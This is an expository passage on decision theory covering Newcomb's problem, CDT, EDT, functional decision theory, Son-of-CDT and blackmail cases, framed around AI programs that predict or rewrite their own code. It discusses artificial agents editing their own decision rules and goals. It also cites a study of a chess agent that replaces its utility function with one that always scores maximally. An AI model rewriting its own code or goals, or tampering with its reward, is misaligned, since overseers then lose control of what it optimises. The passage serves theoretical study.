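A program can have integrity in this sense and still face a predictor that knows more than it does. The predictor runs the program's code with the same beliefs, desires and decision rule. It knows more only because it finishes the calculation first, not because of any hidden influence.

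Ahmed makes a similar point, in a passage that Neal quotes, about two prisoners who deliberate in the same way. One prisoner's choice is still relevant to what the other will do even if she knows her own initial beliefs, or her inclinations halfway through. It would become irrelevant only if she also knew where her deliberation ends, and she can find that out only by deciding. In the deliberation models, this means that *g* stays large until the choice is no longer open.

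Suppose that *g* does shrink as Huttegger describes, and the program turns towards two-boxing in the tenth round. The predictor's run of the program also reaches the tenth round, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the program collects $1,000. If the program had been written to stop after the first round, it would have one-boxed and collected the million. EDT and CDT now agree, but reaching that agreement costs the EDT agent $999,000.

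Neal identifies another gap in the tickle defence. A lesion might make people smoke by making them more likely to accept CDT, without affecting what they want. Everyone could then have the same beliefs and the same craving, so there would be no informative tickle to notice. Eells had argued that this cannot happen to rational agents, because they all use the correct decision rule. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so whichever side is right, some of them have persisted in a mistake about decision theory. A program can close this gap more easily than a person can, because its decision rule is written in its code, but it still has to apply the rule to find out what it will do.

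Soares and Fallenstein say Eells's defence does not apply to a case they call Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay on receiving the message. In the message, she explains all of this without saying which of the two is true.

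When the message arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

| | Scandal (0.4 per cent) | No scandal (99.6 per cent) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No message; loses $150 million | Message; pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
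| Agent that would refuse | Message; loses $150 million | No message; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely for both agents. Because the EDT agent is willing to pay, it receives the demand in nearly every case where there is no scandal, and on average it loses $99.6 million more than the CDT agent. One-boxers often argue against two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Here a CDT agent could use the same argument against an EDT agent.

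Noticing an inclination to pay doesn't help the EDT agent, since the researcher has predicted the payment itself. As long as the agent might still refuse, refusing would mean that there is a scandal. The case is less damaging to Jeffrey's ratifiability test. If the agent has decided to pay, the message implies that there is no scandal, and the agent would save $100 million by refusing. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, while refusing is. This result requires the researcher to predict the agent's decision but miss any later slip, where the agent fails to do what it decided. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate a perfect predictor, and if the researcher also foresees such slips, supposing that the agent decides to pay and then refuses means supposing that there is a scandal.

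### Predictors that rely on statistics

Neal suspects that the tickle defence is too clever, and that people approve of smoking in the lesion case because they reason causally without noticing. His own case for two-boxing concerns statistical predictors, which could exist today. With such a predictor, schooling, genes, books or other shared influences may link an agent's choice to the forecast. Neal argues that an agent who knew exactly which influences were at work should clearly take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible set of influences, he concludes that the agent should take both boxes even without knowing them. Ahmed's reply to Pollock applies here too, because an EDT agent denies that the choice that is best after learning the facts must also be best before learning them.

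Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem to make the causal answer more intuitive. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, and fills everyone's opaque box if most people will one-box or no one's if most will two-box. Participants know that 80 per cent of the population will make the same choice, but not which choice. An EDT agent that considers itself typical treats its own choice as evidence about the majority, so it one-boxes. But everyone in a given population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

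This is a strong case for two-boxing, but it doesn't settle the one-boxers' question about who gets rich. If there are many such populations of equal size, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority, four in five one-boxers belong to populations whose boxes are full. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. That leaves the original disagreement over whether this comparison should matter to a single agent, which can't change the population it belongs to.

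Self-knowledge weakens the correlation between an agent's choice and a statistical predictor's forecast, but does not necessarily eliminate it. In one of Neal's calculations, a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time overall. An agent knows it has a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of the population shares. If the agent has no idea how people with that trait choose, it should put the chance that the predictor is right about it at about 56 per cent. That is still well above the 50.05 per cent at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

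The agent could break the link by learning how the predictor treats its category, as the philosophy student facing the oracle did. But this is information about the predictor, so the agent won't find it in its own source code.

### Could the agent be the predictor's copy?

Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction of a human being would require a detailed simulation of that person's thoughts, and that this changes what CDT recommends. The simulated person would be conscious and would have the same thoughts as the original, so someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't tell which of the two they were. If they are the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. If they are the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. With equal probabilities, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

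½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the predictor's accuracy. The causal margin is about half as large when *R* is near 1 because it includes the effect of only one of the two decisions.

Neal also finds a case in which the agent should randomise. A predictor that can't simulate someone perfectly might run three simulations and predict the majority choice. Suppose the original and all three copies one-box with probability *p*, each using its own source of randomness. The original's expected winnings are highest when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6000, or *p* is about 0.9998. They are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if it always one-boxed. Neal uses this gain to argue against the idea that an agent and its copies must be treated as a single chooser, since here they do better by sometimes choosing differently.

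A program that randomizes its choice would need real randomness, because a predictor could copy a stored seed along with the code. Settling on a probability can also create a new "tickle", an inner sign of what the predictor has done. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and a predictor that can tell which group each person is in. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. But someone who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full, and so has no reason to leave the $1,000 even if the random draw comes up "one box".

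Even a small probability of being the copy is enough to favour one-boxing. If the agent's probability of being the copy is *c*, one-boxing has the higher causal value when *c* × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *c*) × 1,000, which is true when *c* is above 1/1001. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is the original should therefore still one-box.

The step depends on what the copy wants. Neal grants that a copy with no interest in the original's winnings would have no reason to one-box, and that CDT would then recommend two-boxing as usual. He finds such indifference bizarre in a person, but a program could easily have it because of how someone wrote its goal. If the goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account, the copy wants the same money as the original. If the goal is to increase a number stored in the program's own memory, the copy has a separate number, and filling the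 original's box doesn't increase it.

The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulated copy. Giving the original a certificate that says it is the original would not help, because an accurate predictor has to show the copy a certificate too. If the copy received none, the simulation would show only what the program does without a certificate, and the forecast would be wrong for a program that two-boxes when it sees one. This part of the argument therefore holds up well for any predictor that works by faithful simulation.

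Consciousness makes the argument harder to apply to AI. Neal says that if a simulation were not conscious, a person would know they were not the simulation and should treat the predictor like a statistical one. He asks whether two computers running the same AI in identical artificial environments would produce two conscious beings or one, but leaves this open. A program can arguably choose without settling these questions. It can estimate the probability that the predictor is using its present run, and calculate the effects of its output in each case.

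If a predictor proves what the program will do without running it, the program cannot be a simulated copy inside the predictor. A CDT program that knows this will two-box and find the opaque box empty, although it would have one-boxed against an equally accurate simulator with the same payoffs. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing against both predictors, because it tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled.

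## What would a causal reasoner rewrite itself into before it is predicted?

A CDT program that already faces the boxes will take both, unless it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. If it can edit its own code and hears about the problem early enough to affect the prediction, it will rewrite itself to take only one box.

### Rewriting before the predictor reads the code

Suppose a CDT agent knows that a perfect predictor will read its code tomorrow and that it will face Newcomb's problem the day after. Today it can keep its code or install a program that always one-boxes. The agent evaluates each option by what it would cause.

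If the agent keeps its code, the predictor will read a CDT program. That program will two-box, because by the time it chooses, its choice can't affect what is in the box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent installs the one-boxing program, the predictor reads that program and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The rewrite causes both the prediction and the choice, so under CDT the whole $999,000 difference counts as its effect. If the predictor is right only nine times in ten, the difference is still $799,000.

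The agent would gain even more from a program that convinces the predictor it will one-box and then takes both boxes, but a predictor who reads the code will notice the trick. The agent must also replace the part of itself that decides on later rewrites. If a CDT routine can still edit the code after the predictor has filled the box, it will change the program back to two-boxing to gain $1,000, and the predictor will foresee this from the code.

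*The Newcomb Problem* (Burgess 2004) divides the problem into two stages in much the same way. The first stage ends when the predictor has obtained the information it will use, which happens before it fills the box. During this stage, an agent can influence the prediction and should commit itself to one-boxing. Once the stage is over, Burgess thinks the evidence clearly supports two-boxing.

### A second chance to rewrite

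An agent that misses its chance to rewrite itself before it is predicted may get another chance later, and CDT then gives the opposite advice. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
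| *t* = 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Become a cooperator, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1 |
| *t* = 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| *t* = 3 | The agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves | Don't become a cooperator |
| *t* = 4 | The two play each other | Defect, if still using CDT |

At *t* = 1 there is only one program, and both players will later run whatever the agent writes. They will both cooperate if it rewrites itself into a cooperator, and both defect if it stays as it is.

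Suppose the agent does nothing at *t* = 1. At *t* = 3 the copy is a separate program, so the agent can't causally affect it by rewriting itself. Under CDT, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy is likely to do, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

The agent would therefore sacrifice up to one unit at *t* = 1 to become a cooperator, and up to one unit at *t* = 3 to stop anyone from turning it into one. Its preferences haven't changed, and it has learned nothing surprising. Soares and Fallenstein argue that preferences alone don't determine what an agent maximises. The agent also needs a way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, and they call the two together its "optimization target". A CDT agent works this out by holding fixed whatever its present act doesn't cause. At *t* = 1 the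 agent's act affects the copy's behaviour, but at *t* = 3 it doesn't, so the optimization target has changed.

Some defenders of CDT see nothing wrong with this. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, discusses a case where the shift costs money for certain. An agent plays a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $100 as the large prize and nothing in the visible box, and then bets on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that applies CDT one step at a time can end up one-boxing and then betting that the predictor was right. Two-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong would have paid $50 more whatever the predictor had forecast.

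The commentary accepts this result. It argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. On this view, the agent is no more irrational than two prisoners who would both have done better with a different pair of choices. This is a reasonable defence of an agent that can't settle its later choices in advance. But a program that can rewrite itself at *t* = 1 does control what it will do at *t* = 4, and by CDT's own standard it should use that control.

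### Deriving Son-of-CDT

A CDT agent could write programs other than one that always one-boxes. Suppose it can write any list of instructions that specifies an act for every situation it might meet. It will judge each instruction by what installing it now would cause.

If the predictor will read the new code, an instruction to one-box causes it to fill the box and is worth $1,000,000, while an instruction to two-box is worth $1,000. If the predictor has already made its prediction from the old code, the rewrite doesn't affect what is in the box, so an instruction to two-box is worth $1,000 more than an instruction to one-box. A causal reasoner would therefore rewrite itself to one-box against predictors that read the new code and two-box against those that relied on the old code.

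Decision theorists call the resulting program Son-of-CDT. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will from then on do whatever a causal reasoner at time *t* would have ranked best. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, places the theory between CDT and updateless decision theory. Son-of-CDT chooses as if it controlled everything logically linked to its choice, but only where the link runs through events that its own creation caused. Any successors it writes keep the original moment of creation as the cutoff.

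This split depends on which code the predictor used, though people often describe it as a split by date. Suppose someone copied the agent's code last year, the agent rewrites itself today, and a predictor first reads the copy next month. The rewrite doesn't change the copy, so son-of-CDT two-boxes against this predictor, as it would against one that finished its prediction years ago.

### When the agent doesn't know whether it has been read

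An agent may be unsure whether it is too late. Let *s* be its probability that a perfect predictor has already read the code and fixed the forecast. A rewrite that makes the agent one-box in every case gains $999,000 if the code is still unread and loses $1,000 if it isn't. On average it gains

(1 − *s*) × 999,000 − *s* × 1,000

which is positive when *s* is below 0.999. Son-of-CDT gains (1 − *s*) × 999,000, because it two-boxes if the predictor relied on the old code and so avoids the loss.

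| Probability that the code has been read | Average gain from always one-boxing | Average gain from Son-of-CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $899,000 | $899,100 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 | $499,500 |
| 0.999 | $0 | $999 |
| 0.9999 | −$900 | $99.90 |

So a CDT agent should make the cruder rewrite even if it is 99 per cent sure that it is too late. If the predictor is only 90 per cent accurate, the threshold for *s* falls only slightly, to 0.99875.

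Son-of-CDT is worth at most $1,000 more than the cruder rewrite, and it is worth that much only if the agent can learn, before choosing, which code the predictor used. If it can't, it has to make the same choice whichever code that was, and one-boxing is the better choice whenever *s* is below 0.999.

CDT gives all these figures by treating a forecast based on the old code as settled, even if the predictor made it by working out what the old code would rewrite itself into. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case involves such a predictor.

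### Is the successor really that tidy?

An obvious objection to the split is that a CDT agent should choose whichever successor would do the most to bring about what it wants, so it should write a program that one-boxes against everyone. That program would end up richer than Son-of-CDT against a predictor who had foreseen the rewrite from the old code.

CDT credits a choice only with what it causes, and choosing a successor can't change a forecast that has already been made. When the agent compares successors, it therefore gives the old forecast the same probability under each of them, so a program that one-boxes against everyone looks $1,000 worse in this case than one that two-boxes. The objection would succeed if starting a new program made the predictor forecast again, but then the forecast would depend on the new code, and Son-of-CDT would one-box too. The split therefore still correctly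 describes how CDT treats old forecasts.

This description of the successor is incomplete, because the best program to write also depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. If someone is going to punish agents that use functional decision theory, the engineer shouldn't build one. A CDT agent that rewrites itself is in the engineer's position. If it expects rewards for some feature of its code that has nothing to do with its choices, it will write that feature in.

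Problems can also interfere with each other. In Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the example is a demon who offers the usual two boxes but fills the opaque one only for agents who would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Schwarz calls this Newcomb's Revenge. Everyone should take both boxes in it, and an agent that would one-box in the ordinary problem gets $1,000, while one that would two-box there gets $1,001,000. Suppose the agent expects the ordinary problem with probability *n* and the Revenge with probability *r*, and both predictors will read the new code. Writing in an instruction to one-box in the ordinary problem then gains

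*n* × 999,000 − *r* × 1,000,000

so it pays only if the ordinary problem is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is. A commenter on the essay replied that people reward those they judge trustworthy all the time, whereas almost nobody punishes them for it. That seems right about ordinary life, though Schwarz answered that people in such situations usually care about more than their own payoffs, so the resemblance to Newcomb's problem may be superficial.

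The successor could keep CDT and have different goals. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above cares equally about both payoffs, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3 when the other player cooperates, and cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2 when the other defects. A CDT agent with those goals cooperates whatever it expects of its copy. A selfish agent at *t* = 1 could therefore get its payoff of 2 by rewriting its goals and keeping its decision theory. Caring about others wouldn't help it in Newcomb's problem, but a desire to leave the visible box alone would, if satisfying that desire was worth more than $1,000 to the agent. "Son-of-CDT" is therefore best understood as describing how the successor behaves, since programs that work quite differently inside could behave the same way.

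### What the agent must foresee

The argument so far assumes that the agent understands what a rewrite will do to it and judges the result by its current goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show what happens without these assumptions. In their model, every act has an ordinary part, such as moving a chess piece, and a part that selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet its goals. They compare three kinds of agent.

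| Agent | How it predicts its later acts | Which goals it uses to judge the future | What it does with the power to rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Makes no difference | Those it will have at the time | Gives itself goals that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | From its present policy | Those it has now | May make any change, including a ruinous one |
| Realistic | From the policy it is about to install | Those it has now | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

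Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent types the command. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before towards its total score, so scoring 1 at every step gives 1/(1 − γ), the maximum. A realistic agent wants to win at chess and sees that the command would make it stop trying, so it leaves the bug alone. An ignorant agent doesn't realise that the command would change its future behaviour, so it is indifferent to typing it.

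Only a realistic agent has the right reason to make the rewrite that CDT recommends. A hedonistic agent that expected Newcomb's problem wouldn't bother rewriting itself to one-box, since it could make itself perfectly content with $1,000. An ignorant agent would expect to keep choosing as it does now, however it rewrote itself.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent installs will choose as well, by the agent's original goals, as the policy it started with. The proof assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the environment has no access to the agent's internals. It fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads the agent's code, because what the agent finds in the opaque box then depends on which program it installed. The proof therefore doesn't rule out installing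 a program that gives up $1,000 the old one would have taken. An agent that already chooses optimally gains nothing by changing its policy unless the policy is itself a cause of the payoff, as it is when a predictor reads it.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how each of its actions will modify it, and they would like a later theory to let the agent learn this instead. An agent preparing for a predictor must also judge how the predictor will react to its new code.

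### Theories that recommend something else

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so a rule can be used to choose among rules. He called a rule self-recommending if it selects itself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) makes this precise using comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem. A decision problem consists of the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the available acts. Given certain beliefs and preferences, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

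No sensible decision rule recommends following itself in every circumstance. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads, and knows that she will forget this before she can bet. She would rather follow a strategy of betting on heads than one of trusting her later beliefs. Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to lose information, to change their preferences or to break their own rule.

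CDT and EDT both still fail. To show this for EDT, Meacham uses Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because its choice gives it no evidence about contents it can already see. The predictor expects this and leaves out the million. Before looking, the agent would much prefer a rule of always taking one box.

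Meacham's example for CDT has no predictor. Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster. She loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have got almost the whole apple and no penalty if she had followed a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces.

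A decision rule that fails to recommend its own use is a bigger problem for programs than for people. A person who accepts CDT and wishes she didn't may be stuck with it, but a program that can edit its own code will stop using the rule once it finds a reason to. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether designers could then leave decision theory to the machine, which would presumably correct its own mistakes. They think not, because CDT would produce a successor that still does badly against predictors who used the old code, and the successor would not identify this as a flaw.

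### Wanting to become a one-boxer

None of this persuades a committed two-boxer that one-boxing is rational. Schwarz agrees that an agent who can commit itself before the prediction should do so, and says this is uncontroversial. But in his view the agent makes its whole decision at that point, turning its later self into an automaton that takes one box without deliberating. A rational agent may therefore end up one-boxing, but it can't rationally decide to one-box when the boxes are in front of it.

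Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before the afternoon and keep it even if you don't drink. Burgess concludes that an agent can have a reason to intend an act but no reason to perform it.

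Gibbard and Harper defend two-boxing more bluntly, saying that anyone who pays people for being predictably irrational will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this consistent but weak as an argument. It shows only that the acts CDT recommends are rational by CDT's own standard, and a one-boxer can reply that the rational act is the one that reliably brings a reward in advance.

It is also hard to distinguish deciding from carrying out a plan in a program. Son-of-CDT looks at how the predictor obtained its information, calculates, and picks an act, so it doesn't return "one-box" in every case. If this doesn't count as deciding, it is unclear why what the CDT program did before the rewrite would. A two-boxer can still make the separate objection that Son-of-CDT decides by the wrong standard.

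### Is it the agent's fault that it can't commit?

Another defence of standard decision theory attributes the agent's losses to its circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present several stories like that of Eve and the apple. In one, God repeatedly offers Donald Trump two extra days in Heaven if he first spends one more day in Hell. Each offer is worth accepting, but if he accepts them all, he stays in Hell forever. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if each of an agent's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticising the agent. In their view, the agent does badly because it can't bind itself to a plan, and some situations leave such agents worse off.

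Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it. In the published version of the paper, Meacham (2010) distinguishes between binding as having strong willpower and binding as having an extra act available that leads straight to the outcome of a whole plan. Arntzenius and colleagues need the second meaning, since an agent that always follows decision theory can't use willpower to break with it. Self-modification fits this meaning well, because one act of rewriting settles all the choices that follow.

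The principle would excuse several failures of EDT. In an example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. If an EDT agent is told that it will win, it prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if it is told that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2, so it always bets on the Red Sox. Over the ten games it loses an average of $7, while a CDT agent, which ignores the predictor and bets on the Yankees, wins an average of $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing the predictor would also bet on the Yankees.

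Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that giving an agent the power to bind itself produces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. Omniscience would also save agents from many losses, but nobody excuses a theory on the grounds that its followers aren't omniscient. The excuse would work if no rule could avoid these losses without binding, but Meacham describes one that does. It tells agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act, given their initial beliefs. He admits that the rule has odd results of its own.

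This objection is persuasive, and it applies to programs as well as people, since many programs can't edit their own code or won't get the chance in time. The Binding Principle also fails to excuse CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes its forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent in that position will see no reason to bind itself to one-boxing, even if it has unlimited power to do so, and will leave with $1,000.

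## What if the predictor read the code before the rewrite?

Son-of-CDT, the successor a causal reasoner would write for itself, treats any prediction made from the agent's old code as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case called Retro Blackmail to show how much an agent can lose by doing this.

### Retro Blackmail

An AI researcher has a copy of a wealthy artificial agent's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million to deactivate it. She dislikes risk, so she will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. The agent knows all of this, and the researcher allows for the possible rewrite in her forecast.

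Suppose she can predict perfectly, from her copy of the original code, whether the agent will rewrite itself. If it will, she doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing. If it won't, she collects $100 million. A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself, even though the decision looks easy.

| | Researcher expects refusal, so no virus | Researcher expects payment, so virus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites itself to refuse | Loses nothing | Loses $150 million |
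| Agent keeps its code | Loses nothing | Loses $100 million |

The rewrite doesn't alter the researcher's copy, so the dominance argument from Newcomb's problem applies again. If she expects refusal, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. If she expects payment, the rewrite costs the agent another $50 million, because it can no longer give in.

Let *p* be the agent's probability that the code it is studying would decline the rewrite. Under CDT, the rewrite's expected cost is then *p* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that *p* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal diagram. In that case the agent would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the protection. It would then also pay the blackmailer, lose a total of $149 million, and consider itself $1 million better off.

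A CDT agent would refuse the rewrite even before the researcher obtained the original code, because she will base her prediction on that code no matter how the agent has changed by then.

The CDT agent reasons that the researcher's model of it chooses independently. If the model chooses the rewrite, the agent is safe anyway, and if the model doesn't, the agent is better off being able to pay. Another agent might reason that the model starts from the same code and is given the same problem, so it will reach the same conclusion. If this agent decides to rewrite itself, the model will too, and the researcher will leave the agent alone.

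With a perfect forecaster, two of the four outcomes in the table can't happen, because the agent and an exact model of it must either both rewrite themselves or both not. In the remaining two outcomes, the agent rewrites itself and loses nothing, or doesn't and loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that compares only these two.

### Logical dependence

The model and the agent are linked by logical dependence, meaning that both results follow from the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure, but not certain, that the other shows the same, because a hardware fault could make them differ. Neither calculator affects the other. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such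 link, because if one owner had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link "subjunctive dependence" and treat ordinary causation as a special case of it. If a calculator had given a different answer, a scribe copying it down would have written something different, and so would someone doing the same sum on another calculator.

Functional decision theory (FDT) puts this kind of dependence where CDT has causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules in nearly the same form:

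- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(act = *a*), observations = *x*)
- FDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is the payoff, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is its diagram of what depends on what. do(…) marks an intervention, which sets a variable and changes only what depends on it. FDT(P, G, *x*) is the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. The agent can have a variable for that output without knowing its value, by the same technique that lets a program contain its own text.

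In Newcomb's problem, the two theories work from different diagrams:

```
CDT    disposition → forecast → opaque box → payoff
       disposition → act → payoff
       (the agent sets "act")

FDT    output of FDT → forecast → opaque box → payoff
       output of FDT → act → payoff
       (the agent sets "output of FDT")
```

A CDT agent two-boxes because setting its act does not change the forecast. An FDT agent sets the output of its calculation, which changes both the act and the forecast. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the FDT agent values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

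An FDT agent therefore does not need to rewrite itself. Its original code already makes it one-box, even if the predictor read that code long before the agent heard of the problem, and the predictor can see this from the code. The same code makes the agent refuse to pay in Retro Blackmail, and the researcher can see that too.

An FDT agent that expects to one-box sticks with that choice even though it is almost sure that the opaque box is full. To evaluate two-boxing, it has to suppose that its calculation returns "two-box", and in that case the predictor would very probably have left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this reasoning involves no belief in signals travelling back in time.

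FDT also differs from EDT. In the smoking case, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, an FDT agent smokes. The lesion doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so the agent holds the risk of cancer fixed when it imagines choosing differently. Yudkowsky illustrates the contrast with a CDT agent that is offered two binding commitments in advance. The agent would accept a commitment to one-box but reject a commitment not to smoke, because abstaining wouldn't lower its risk of cancer. An FDT agent one-boxes and smokes, as the CDT agent would prefer in advance, without needing a commitment. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent should take both boxes against a statistical predictor that bases its forecasts on, say, people's schooling and not on how they reason.

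### Setting the act or setting the rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives a neater way to compare the theories. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable behind it, called its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its direct causes. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the act, and another from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the forecast. With U for the payoff, the three theories evaluate

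- EDT: E(U | act = *a*, observations)
- CDT: E(U | do(act = *a*), observations)
- FDT: E(U | do(rule = *r*))

An EDT agent treats its act as evidence about its rule, and so about the forecast. A CDT agent sets the act directly, which gives it no evidence about the rule. An FDT agent sets the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast. Like updateless decision theory, the FDT formula also leaves out the agent's observations.

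Setting the rule isn't enough to protect an agent whose code someone has already copied. Suppose an agent and its twin each compile the same source code into a working program. Intervening on the agent's rule could mean changing the program on its own machine, which doesn't affect the twin. It could also mean changing what the source code compiles to on every machine, which changes the twin too. The paper calls the first notion of causation physical and the second logical, and FDT uses the logical one.

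One could also apply CDT to rules while keeping the physical notion. According to the paper, such an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the agent's rule, but still defects against its twin. Retro Blackmail is closer to the twin case, because the researcher works from her own copy. Soares and Fallenstein confirm that a policy-selecting version of CDT would still pay her. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends a policy-based form of CDT as a rival to FDT. Any such theory must specify when an agent's policy begins, since a policy that begins after the theft can't cause a forecast made from the stolen code.

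Despite its advantage, FDT needs probabilities that are harder to find than CDT's or EDT's. For CDT, one could assign acts at random to similar agents and record what happens to them. For EDT, it would be enough to watch what similar agents do and how they fare. But nobody can yet describe an experiment that would show how the world would differ if a program returned a different output wherever it runs. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls this FDT's epistemic problem, and solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causation. It seems obvious that an exact copy's output would change too, but much less obvious whether the educated guess of a researcher who skims the code would change.

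### Refusing to pay when the demand has arrived

Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, finds some of FDT's advice insane. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin the victim, but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. According to FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim has already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. The philosopher William MacAskill objects on similar grounds that FDT tells agents to turn down guaranteed payoffs.

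How strange FDT's advice is depends on how good the predictor is. Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse, and suppose that she always targets those who would pay. Being a payer then costs the amount of the demand. Being a refuser costs *e* times the damage. An FDT agent refuses only if

*e* < demand / damage

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage, so the limit on *e* is one in a thousand. If *e* is 0.0009, an FDT agent refuses even after it receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it. If ruin in Schwarz's example is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the victim should refuse only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million. In Retro Blackmail the limit is two-thirds, so an FDT agent would refuse even if the researcher were quite bad at spotting refusers.

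So FDT recommends accepting ruin to save $1 only when people who would refuse to pay almost never face that choice. That answers part of the objection. But an FDT agent that does face the choice knows it could escape for $1 and still chooses ruin.

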